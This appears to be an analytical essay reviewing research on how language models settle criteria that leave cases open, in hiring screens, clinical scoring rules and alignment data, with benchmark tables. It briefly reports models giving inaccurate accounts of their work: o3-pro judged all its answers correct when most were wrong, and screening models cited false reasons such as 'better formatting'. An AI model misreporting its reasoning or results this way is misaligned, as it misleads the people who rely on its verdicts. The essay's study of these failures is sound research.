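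Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model interprets a term with several legitimate readings and returns only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over and justify meanings. They cite an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, to test the word's ordinary meaning. The model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare definitions, weigh the policy at stake and publish reasons that a later court could criticise.

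They accept that people and institutions settle on one reading of ambiguous terms all the time, but give three reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so any tendency to read a term one way affects many decisions. People are perhaps more likely to treat an answer as final, rather than as something to think about, when it comes from a model. And institutions usually settle meanings through recognisable procedures, with named authors and a route of appeal, while a model's answer has none of these.

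Their argument is conceptual, and the three reasons are not equally strong. The point about scale is hard to dispute. The point about finality is a claim about how people behave. They hedge it, but Fox's inability to name a grant he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT is consistent with it. The third reason compares models with institutions at their best. Lipsky's welfare workers often settled the meaning of a rule silently, under pressure, and left no record that a client could challenge, so replacing them with a model may remove very little procedure.

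A model might be fairer than human decision-makers. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees AI as a possible remedy for inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, and Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, also list consistency among its potential benefits. If twenty recruiters each have their own view of half-time work, an applicant's chances depend on who opens the file. Using one model for everybody removes that variation, but only if the model gives the same answer each time, which LLM judges often fail to do. An applicant who fails under the model's reading also fails everywhere the model is used, and can't try again with another recruiter. An employer can get the same consistency by publishing a rule, as OPM did for part-time work, which applicants can then read and dispute.

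Models also have to resolve some ambiguity to be useful, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. A recruiter with 500 applications does not want to be asked 500 times what "relevant" means. Their point seems right, and it limits the complaint to readings that a model leaves unstated or that nobody with authority over the criteria would have chosen.

### Interpretation inside alignment

The same gap exists in the principles that developers use to shape models. Alignment is the attempt to make a model act on intended values, which developers often state as principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, analyses these principles through hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. In the version associated with Hans-Georg Gadamer, understanding a text already involves applying it. A principle's demands therefore become definite only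 in relation to a particular case, much as Hart's council has no view on toy cars until it has to consider one.

Razeghi's evidence comes from an audit by Buyl and colleagues of alignment data, which is made by having a person or a model pick the better of two answers. In a large portion of the comparisons, the stated principles conflicted or favoured neither answer. The label records which answer was picked but not which principle was overridden, so a data set can appear to follow its principles even when the labellers relied heavily on their own discretion.

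A model facing an unclear request may answer, refuse or ask a question, and Razeghi treats each as a way of applying the model's principles. A test that presents two ready-made answers therefore cannot show how often the model would have asked. If each response gets a penalty between 0 and 1, the average penalty on the model's own responses can differ from the average on the ready-made ones by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If a model asks for clarification 30% of the time and the test set contains no such responses, this distance is at least 0.3. The distance is only an upper limit, so the actual difference in average penalty may be smaller.

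Razeghi's opening claim that general principles "rarely determine their own application" is probably too strong. Hart and Wittgenstein both allow for plain cases, and in many of the audit's comparisons every relevant principle favoured the same answer.

### Who holds the discretion

If developers and labellers settle some questions during training, the organisation that later writes a prompt does not control all of the discretion in its own decisions. Park (2026), a Bank for International Settlements researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three levels of control in *Behavioural feasible set*. The vendor trains the model, the organisation sets up prompts and workflows, and the user asks the questions and judges the answers. The organisation can change only the second and third levels.

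The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a model can produce within the limits of its training. Park defines it as every distribution of answers p for which D(p‖p₀) ≤ κ. Here p₀ is the model's distribution of answers to a neutral prompt, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and κ is the largest divergence from p₀ that training allows. If a model choosing between two options favours one with probability q, moving it to an even split requires a κ of at least −½ ln(4q(1 − q)). This minimum is 0.51 when q is 90% and 1.61 when q is 99%, so strong defaults are disproportionately hard to reverse.

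Park tested this on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. One option in each dilemma matched the values that vendors publish, and in this case it was halting production. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal means that a model chose the vendor-style option at least half the time under the neutral prompt but less than half the time under a given pressure.

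| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor-style option at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The choice of vendor mattered most when a decision affected third parties. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of those tests, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model ever reversed on physical safety or honesty, and Park accepts that such limits can be beneficial.

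Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment does not show this. Each of the three pressures was only a sentence or two long, and none gave the model a rule to apply. A firm that wrote "continue production while contamination is below the legal limit" might have got a different answer. In the dilemmas where the unaligned Llama initially favoured the vendor-style option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to count as a reversal, and its flexibility may have been mostly indifference. All four models were small, and larger ones may respond differently to context.

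A second experiment is closer to an ordinary open case. Park gave both versions of Llama eight decisions, such as how to cut costs, with a reasonable request from each of five groups, and asked them to rank the groups by priority. The prompt did not indicate whose interests should prevail. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of 400 rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The priorities were still about as unequal, so training had replaced one unstated trade-off rule with another.

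Whoever writes the criteria can settle such questions first, and the operator can settle those that remain. In the NEH case neither defined DEI, so OpenAI's training influenced which reading ChatGPT used. McMahon still held the government responsible for the result. An operator can reduce the vendor's influence somewhat by writing down a premise, but only for questions someone has anticipated.

Park suggests, without testing the idea, that firms will tend to delegate the decisions they find most contentious, because relying on a model's defaults lets them avoid an internal argument. For example, a hiring committee that cannot agree on whether years of half-time work count could have a model produce a shortlist without resolving the disagreement.

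## Tests in which the criteria cannot settle the case

Park's stakeholder rankings suggest that training supplies a trade-off rule when a prompt omits one. But nobody could call any single ranking unjustified, because the prompt asked for a ranking. Other researchers have built tests that can show when a verdict is unsupported. They write cases that the criteria provably leave open, allow the model to answer that the case can't be decided, and count how often it decides anyway. They also include settled cases, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always declining to decide.

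### When a rubric supports a winner

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench (November 2026) to test conflicts between criteria. It relies on a condition they call specification support. For two answers, A and B, let x₁ be the difference between them on the first criterion, x₂ the difference on the second, and so on. A difference is positive if A is better, negative if B is better and zero if they are equal. A weighting gives each criterion a share w₁, w₂ and so on, with no share below zero and all of them adding up to 1. The rubric permits some set of weightings, which may be all of them if its author never mentioned weights. A is a supported winner only if

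w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > 0

for every permitted weighting, where d is the number of criteria. B is a supported winner only if the sum is below zero for every permitted weighting. In all other cases the rubric supports neither.

In the earlier example about getting to campus, each answer passes the two criteria that the other fails, so the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their weighted sum is +0.40 under the weighting that favours A and −0.40 when the weights are swapped, so neither answer is a supported winner. A program can check this without trying every weighting, by using standard optimisation methods to find the smallest and largest possible sums.

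An author can settle such a case without choosing exact weights. Suppose the author added a rule that naming two travel options and mentioning the cost must each count for at least 0.3. Those two criteria would carry at least 0.6 of the weight, leaving at most 0.4 for the rest. The sum could not fall below 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A would win under every permitted weighting. In general, a rubric settles more cases when its author permits fewer weightings.

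The cautious trade-off rule from the first section is the strict Pareto rule, which defers unless one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It gives the same results as the test above when every criterion must carry some weight and the author has said nothing else about the weights. With five criteria, each of which can favour A, B or neither, there are 3⁵ = 243 patterns. A wins in 31, B wins in 31, and one is a tie on every criterion. The other 180 are conflicts, where each answer is better on at least one criterion, so the rule defers.

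### Exact scores and an explicit rule

TradeoffBench uses simple questions whose answers a program can check, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. In one pair of answers, both correctly give 66, follow the required format and include a required word. Answer A also includes the two supporting facts that the rubric calls for, but exceeds the nine-word limit. Answer B is within the limit but leaves out one of the facts, so A is better on completeness and B on concision.

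In the main test, the models received only the strict Pareto rule and a list such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to label every conflict "underdetermined" and not to infer weights, priorities or a majority rule. The list omitted the names of the criteria, so nothing suggested that one mattered more than another.

Pan and colleagues gave 4,200 such lists to six models that anyone can download, all without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. One answer was clearly better in 2,566 pairs, the two were equal in 289, and 1,345 were conflicts. All six models classified every one of the first two groups correctly, and all six picked winners in some of the conflicts:

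| Model | Conflicts given a winner (of 1,345) | Share | Same winner after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 18% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 26% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81% | 176 |

Most of these picks depended on the order of the answers. Only 577 of the 2,233 went to the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels. GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A in both orders for 766 pairs. Mistral picked a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria was labelled A.

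All 577 stable picks favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Counting criteria amounts to weighting them equally, so it is less neutral than it can seem. If A is ahead on four criteria and B on one, A leads by 0.60 under equal weights. If B's criterion counts for 0.6 and the others for 0.1 each, B leads by 0.20. Many people would prefer the second weighting if B's one criterion were correctness and A's four included format and length. However, the majority pattern describes only about a quarter of all picks, and the 577 come from 282 different pairs, because several models often made the same choice.

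By the definitions used so far, these picks are errors more than latent discretion, because the models did not follow the prompt's instruction for handling a conflict. They also had to reply with a single label, so they could not state a premise. The test therefore shows that models of this size may return a verdict even when instructed not to.

The same six models decided far more often when they were simply asked which answer was better overall. The prompt gave them the text of both answers and the rubric, and allowed A, B or a tie. They named a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. The rubric would not have settled any of these conflicts, even if correctness had to count at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as any other criterion. Many people use LLM judges this way, giving them a list of criteria and asking for the better answer.

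### What reasoning fixes

Pan and colleagues also ran three models with reasoning switched on and off. They tested all 243 patterns in both orders and three formats, with three repeats, which produced 9,720 judgments on conflicts for each setting. The models named a winner 2,075 times without reasoning and twice with it. In one of the two, Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry that favoured B, and in the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but chose the majority side. With reasoning, the models also got all 3,402 settled cases right, so they had not simply learned to decline.

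Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when it received a list of categories, but in only 8% when the same information was in a table. An employer who tested a prompt in one format could get quite different behaviour after reformatting it.

Reasoning models therefore seem able to follow a stated trade-off rule when they have exact scores. It is less clear what they do without a stated rule, so the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, the one frontier model in the study, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. When the prompt contained the strict Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol named no winners in these 400 presentations. Two smaller reasoning models did worse, with Qwen3.8-27B naming 31 winners and Qwen3-8B naming 84. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400.

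GPT-6.1-sol's own scores showed a conflict in all 176 cases and matched the verified scores exactly in 153, so misreading the answers does not explain these verdicts. In 119 of them, the model gave no premise for preferring one side, and 52 of those responses contained only the scores and the verdict. This is a clear example of latent discretion, because the model recorded that each answer was better on something and then named a winner without explaining which criterion mattered more. The two prompts are harder to compare because the one with the rule also asked for a verdict alone, so both the instruction and the output format changed.

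GPT-6.1-sol stated its premises more often when it compared ordinary AI answers. Pan and colleagues took 73 pairs of answers from MultiPref for which all four human raters agreed on which answer, if either, was better on each criterion. When the trade-offs were not specified, the model named a winner in 36 comparisons that it had itself scored as conflicts, and it stated a premise in 29 of them. Perhaps the model is more likely to explain a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness than one between a missing fact and a word limit.

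Even when a rule is stated, the model still has to score each criterion. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four raters found the same conflict, so under the strict Pareto rule the models should have deferred. Each model judged these pairs in both orders with the rule in its prompt. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses, Qwen3-8B in 25 of 46, Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46 and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. Each of these choices followed the rule, because the model had scored the criteria in a way that removed the conflict. For example, if the raters find A more helpful and B more truthful, but the model scores the two as equally truthful, the rule makes A the winner.

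Covilla's fruit inspector used judgment both to decide whether the fruit was rotten and to choose a penalty. A judge also works in two steps, and a trade-off rule controls only the second. Judgment in the first step may be harder to notice, because a score for truthfulness looks like a finding of fact. Four raters can also agree and be wrong, so in some of these verdicts the model may have scored better than they did.

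### Missing facts

The same kind of test works for missing facts, as with the CHADS₂ patients earlier. Researchers call a case determinable if its missing facts cannot change the verdict. The Glasgow-Imrie score for acute pancreatitis has eight items worth one point each, and a total of three or more means the disease is severe. If only a patient's calcium result is missing, the case is settled as severe when the other seven items give three or more points, and as not severe when they give one or none. If they give two, the case is open because the calcium result would decide the verdict.

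*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 short cases for 16 scoring systems of this kind, written and checked by a physician with ten years of experience. The file was complete in 32 cases, had gaps but still settled the answer in 30, and had gaps that left the answer open in 32. The researchers asked eight models to explain each scoring system, then tested each model only on the systems it had explained correctly, so that ignorance of the rules would not account for its mistakes. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine".

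With complete files, every model was right at least 93% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when facts were missing. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to decline if unsure, and warned that mistakes would get the user fined and imprisoned.

| Model | Settled despite gaps, plain | Settled despite gaps, cautious | Open, plain | Open, cautious |
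|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Under the plain prompt, they did worse on open cases than on settled cases with gaps, mostly by a wide margin. GPT-5.2 recognised only 3 of its 28 open cases.

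Models can give fewer premature verdicts without declining more cases that they could have settled. Under the cautious prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 24 and 20 points on open cases, which the criteria cannot settle, and lost nothing on settled ones. Watanabe and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this trade-off inevitable. Their results do show a tendency towards it, since accuracy on the two kinds of case was negatively correlated across models and prompts (−0.45), and Llama 4 Maverick gained 22 points on open cases but lost 19 on settled ones. The percentages are rough, because each comes from between 21 and 32 cases.

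The researchers examined the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when asked to think step by step. In 102 of them, the model assumed plausible values for the missing facts. One case described a 46-year-old man with pancreatitis. Four of the eight Glasgow-Imrie items were known and all four were normal, so his total could be anything from zero to four. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing results and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then answered "not met", on the grounds that the known indicators were normal.

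The model added the premise that results missing from the file were probably normal. A hospital could adopt that as a rule, which would make "not met" correct, but this prompt contained no such rule. Because the model had written out its reasoning, a doctor could find the assumption and reject it. Under the plain prompt, the doctor might have seen only the verdict.

Another 18 errors came from treating any missing information as decisive. One newborn's file didn't mention muscle tone, but the other signs already gave an Apgar score of seven, and seven or more counts as normal. GPT-5.2 answered that it was unable to determine the result, though muscle tone can only add points.

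Asking the models to check their own answers did not help much. In a separate session, o3-pro reviewed its 32 plain-prompt answers to open cases and judged them all correct, but only 11 were.

### Counting facts instead of checking them

In *When to Stop Asking*, a later study from October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues identified a weakness in the design of ClinDet-Bench. Its incomplete cases were made by progressively removing facts from complete files, so the unsettled cases generally contained fewer facts than the settled ones. A model could therefore score well by relying only on how much the file contained. They call this tendency factor coverage bias and test for it by varying the number of facts independently of whether the case is settled.

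The researchers gave each model two cases, one settled and one open, and asked which had enough information for a decision. The two cases had the same number of missing items and were about equally long. The researchers then added to one of the cases a relevant fact that didn't change whether it was settled or open. As a comparison, they added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. They used nine versions of each of 120 pairs from 15 scoring systems, for a total of 1,080 pairs.

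One pair closely matched the two CHADS₂ patients described earlier: the 80-year-old with heart failure, whose case the criteria settle, and the patient with high blood pressure whose age and stroke history are missing. The added fact was that the second patient was 68. That age earns no point, but a previous stroke would still raise the total from one to three, past the threshold of two, so the case remains open. The irrelevant fact used as the alternative was that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis.

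A model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices, with "reasoning" meaning the highest setting tested:

| Model | No reasoning, original pair | No reasoning, fact added to open case | Reasoning, original pair | Reasoning, fact added to open case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 52.5 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
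| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2 | 49.2 | 10.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5 | 50.8 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

The extra fact made every model more likely to choose the open case as the one with enough information. Adding a fact to the settled case reduced errors or left them unchanged. The overall effect is the error rate with the fact in the open case minus the rate with it in the settled case. For Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, these rates were 23.3% and 4.2%, a difference of about 19 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the difference was 3.3 points, which is too small to rule out chance with 120 pairs.

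Irrelevant text had the opposite effect, so length does not explain the result. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong 47.5% of the time when the irrelevant sentence was in the settled case and 26.7% when it was in the open one. Padding seems to have made a case look less complete. With the settled case padded to about four times its original length, Qwen3.5-9B chose wrongly in 80% of pairs. Reasoning removed most of this effect, but much of the effect of relevant facts remained.

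Fuller files probably settle more cases, so going by the number of facts is often a sensible shortcut. But a four-page résumé that omits the weekly hours for one job may not show whether the applicant meets our three-year requirement, while a few lines describing five years of full-time work in the same role would. Watanabe and colleagues did not test résumés. They also forced a choice between two cases, a format that can exaggerate such biases, and have not tested whether the bias appears when a model judges one case at a time.

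### Written policies and hospital records

Most delegated decisions lack the exact thresholds of clinical scores. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on a written policy, Minnesota's requirement that hospitals report 29 kinds of adverse event. The researchers generated 5,074 incident descriptions for models to classify as reportable, not reportable or uncertain. The facts and the policy settled 3,455 of these cases. Another 1,362 lacked a deciding fact, which the model could ask for. In the remaining 257, the facts were complete, but the policy either did not address the case or contradicted itself. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended status of 87.

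GPT-5 reached the right verdict in 90.2% of all cases, but its F1 score for recognising gaps in the policy was only 12.8 out of 100. F1 is high only when a model flags most of the right cases and few wrong ones. Such gaps made up 5% of the cases, so failing on them hardly affected the overall figure. A hospital that checked GPT-5 on a random sample might have been satisfied with the result.

GPT-5 did much better at detecting missing facts, scoring 77.7 on the same kind of measure. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored higher on missing facts than on policy gaps (83.4 against 57.1), while GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on both (82.2 and 79.7). GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5 on policy gaps suggests that the weakness isn't permanent. However, all 257 policy-gap cases came from only 11 templates, so these scores may not carry over to other gaps or policies.

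Real hospital records are harder, because the model first has to find out what is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 750 audit questions about real patients and let them search the records and the relevant guidelines. The agents could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question was whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A yes requires only one blood test showing a large enough rise in creatinine, but a no requires at least two tests without such a rise, because a single test could miss the peak. If the patient was already on dialysis, the thresholds don't apply, and the case is medically ambiguous however many results the record contains.

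All 16 systems tested on *CliniCARE-Bench* gave firm verdicts too often. In a summary of the results, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that the systems did so in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases that called for deferral, and deferred in 7.3% to 16.5% of those with a definite answer. In one case, a patient had cirrhosis, confusion and fluid in the abdomen, and the systems were asked whether the record established what had triggered the confusion. Answering this required checking the fluid for infection, but nobody had taken a sample. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict anyway, and seven ruled out infection on the basis of blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray.

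Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high changed accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points here, whereas reasoning had nearly eliminated rule violations in TradeoffBench. This is probably because TradeoffBench gave the model everything it needed to see the conflict, while these agents had to notice that a test was missing from a long record.

The correct answers in this benchmark are also less certain than those that can be proved with a scoring system or the strict Pareto rule. The researchers combined the verdicts of three AI systems that applied detailed criteria written by clinicians. The three systems agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the 11 cases on which all three differed. The combined verdicts matched those of independent clinicians on 91% of a calibration sample.

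### How often cases are open

None of these benchmarks measures how often open cases occur in practice, because the researchers chose how many to include. About a third of the cases in both TradeoffBench and ClinDet-Bench are open. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately balanced their hospital cases and warn against reading the proportions as estimates of how often such cases occur in hospitals.

How often such a model decides without support from the criteria depends heavily on the share of cases they leave open. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of conflicts when the trade-offs were unspecified. If it behaved the same way in a job where 2% of cases were open, it would decide fewer than one case in 100 without that support. If half the cases were open, it would decide 22 in 100 that way.

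Human ratings of AI answers give a rough idea of how often criteria fail to settle a case. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to MultiPref raters' own scores, 30% of 4,847 judgments had no winner. In HUMAINE, a four-criterion data set they also used to test declared trade-offs, 22% of 30,425 comparisons had no winner. Both figures include answers that tied on every criterion, and they may not carry over to screening applicants, which is a different task from comparing chatbot answers.

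Measuring the rate for a real employer would mean taking a random sample of applications and checking whether the criteria settle each one. That would be manageable for counting part-time years but much harder for "relevant", because nobody has a list of the readings it permits.

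## Hiring experiments that change one qualification at a time

Terms such as "relevant" make it hard to build hiring tests from provably open cases. Researchers can still learn what a model adds to an employer's criteria by changing only one thing about an applicant and recording how the verdict changes. Economists have tested human recruiters this way for decades, usually by varying the name on a résumé. Newer experiments on models also vary the qualifications, which shows how much each one affects the verdict.

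### Recovering weights from scores

Suppose a model scores applicants out of 10, and a researcher wants to know how much it cares about experience and how much about skills. In a real pool the two tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate. A factorial design solves this by inventing applicants with every combination of attributes. With two attributes there are four applicants, and the model might score them like this:

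| | Skills match | Skills do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Enough experience | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Too little experience | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Too little experience lowers the score by 2.0 points when the skills match and 2.4 when they don't, an average of 2.2. A skill mismatch lowers it by 0.6 points when the applicant has enough experience and 1.0 when they don't, an average of 0.8. If the pool had contained only the applicants who scored 8.0 and 5.0, the researcher would have seen a three-point gap but couldn't have told how much of it came from each cause.

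With more attributes, a regression does the averaging. It finds the numbers that best fit the equation

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_K x_K + ε

Each x is 1 if the applicant differs from a reference applicant in one respect, and 0 otherwise. The reference applicant's predicted score is α, each β is how many points that difference adds or subtracts, and ε is the part of the score the equation doesn't predict. In the example, α is 8.1 and the two coefficients are −2.2 and −0.8. The equation is off by 0.1 for each score because the two shortcomings together lower the score slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. A good fit shows that the model scores applicants as if it were adding up weights, but not that it does so internally.

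### What a freelancing brief left to the model

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied this design to a European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 web developer profiles and 16 project briefs, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 pairings. The model rated each pairing three times, and its scores differed for only 2.48% of pairings. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

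The reference freelancer had a man's European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation on the site and everything the brief asked for. The table gives the main coefficients:

| Difference from the reference freelancer | Change in score | Did the brief cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 | Yes |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the site | −1.2 | No |
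| Distant skill mismatch (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 | Yes |
| Daily rate above or below the €400 offered | −0.3 to −0.6 | Yes |
| Wants remote work when the brief requires presence | −0.5 | Yes |
| Close skill mismatch (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 | Yes |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) | Yes |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 | Yes |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 | No |

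The briefs stated requirements, but neither they nor the prompt gave weights, so the model supplied every number in the middle column. These numbers matter when each candidate has something the other lacks. Suppose one developer has exactly the right skills but only one year of experience, and another has five years but knows Angular instead of Node.js. The equation puts the second ahead by 2.25 − 0.7 = 1.55 points, but a client who needed Node.js from day one would choose the first developer.

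The wording of the brief arguably favours the first developer too. Hoffmann and colleagues' sample brief lists Node.js under "Required Skills" but describes five years of experience as "preferred". Elsewhere they call five years a minimum, so it isn't clear how strict they meant the criterion to be. The two coefficients also measure changes of different sizes. Four missing years is a large shortfall, while a developer who knows Angular still knows JavaScript. Junior profiles with three years of experience would presumably have received a smaller penalty.

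Some of the premises the model added appear in the short explanations it wrote with its scores. It marked down freelancers who charged less than the client was offering, explaining that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile stated their experience separately. It hardly penalised a preference for part-time work, even when the brief was for a full-time contract, and explained that the schedule could be negotiated, which comes close to waiving a requirement. The briefs stated working hours and location in much the same way, yet the model treated only the hours as negotiable.

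Penalizing freelancers for having no reputation on the site goes beyond weighting the brief's criteria, because the brief did not include reputation. The model may have done this because it was asked for the probability of hiring. Clients probably prefer freelancers with good ratings, so the model may have been predicting what a client would do instead of judging who met the brief. An operator who wants to know who meets the brief should probably not ask how likely each freelancer is to be hired.

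The weights also changed with the task. When the model ranked three profiles against each other, skills became by far the most important factor, and experience and reputation counted for much less. Hoffmann and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. They tested only one model, which is now old. They presented an earlier version of the work in 2025.

### Comparisons with human recruiters

Hoffmann and colleagues only proposed a comparison with human recruiters, so we don't know whether recruiters would penalise inexperience as heavily. Recruiters would rate the same invented profiles and then receive recommendations of real freelancers based on their ratings, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. The same regression would then estimate the recruiters' weights.

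Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, did compare people with a model, but looked at choices instead of weights. They hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two applicants for each of ten jobs, and gave the same task to agents running GPT-4o-mini. They scored each recruiter and agent by how closely their choices matched a benchmark of typical model behaviour. The average recruiter scored 1.77 standard deviations below the average agent given only basic instructions. The gap shrank to 0.80 when each agent imitated a particular recruiter's background and saw only the parts of the file the recruiter had opened.

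The human results most resembled a mixture in which about 89% of the weight went to agents that chose at random. The applicants in each pair had roughly equal education and experience, so even careful recruiters often had little basis for a choice and could reasonably choose differently. The model's agents made more similar choices. The design explains some of this difference, because the benchmark came from the model's own behaviour, but the difference also fits the worry that a single model replaces many recruiters' differing preferences with one.

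### When one applicant must be preferred

If an employer has given no weights, nobody can show that a coefficient of −2.25 is wrong. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, get around this by testing pairs of applicants for which the weights make no difference. They propose two axioms that any valid screener should satisfy. Let R(c) be the set of applicant c's qualifications that are relevant to the job:

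- **Strict preference:** if R(c) contains everything in R(c′) and at least one thing more, the screener should prefer c.
- **Indifference:** if R(c) = R(c′), the screener should treat the two as equally qualified.

The first axiom works like the strict Pareto rule. Neither axiom applies to the two developers above, since each has something the other lacks.

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions from an online recruitment site. For each one, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

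The table shows how often each model chose the stronger applicant. In each range, the first figure is for résumés that Claude wrote and the second for those that Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of a model's failures in which it chose the weaker applicant instead of declining.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Failures that chose the weaker applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
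| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |

Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models rarely preferred the weaker applicant. When they failed, they usually called the two applicants equal, which matters less if a person then looks at both résumés. The models' average success rate was 9 percentage points lower on anonymised real résumés edited in the same way than on the invented résumés for software engineers.

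Some of these failures are debatable. In one pair, the stronger applicant's summary had an extra phrase about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models declined to choose. Many recruiters would also ignore that phrase. In another pair, the stronger applicant had a computer science degree and the weaker one listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose. The job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a model could reasonably have decided that the weaker applicant's work history met the requirement. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the case seems open because it depends on what experience is equivalent to a degree.

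Some models did worse on the second axiom. The researchers reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added a name, award or membership that indicated the applicant's race and gender. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose between equally qualified applicants 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, compared with 72% for GPT-4o mini, 37% for Gemma 3 12B and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's rate fell to 84% for nurse practitioner jobs, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 95% to 72% when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

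When models did choose between equally qualified applicants, they sometimes described the qualifications as the same and then gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter reading that explanation would think the model had found a small but real difference, when the criteria gave it no basis for choosing either applicant.

### The same résumés in six formats

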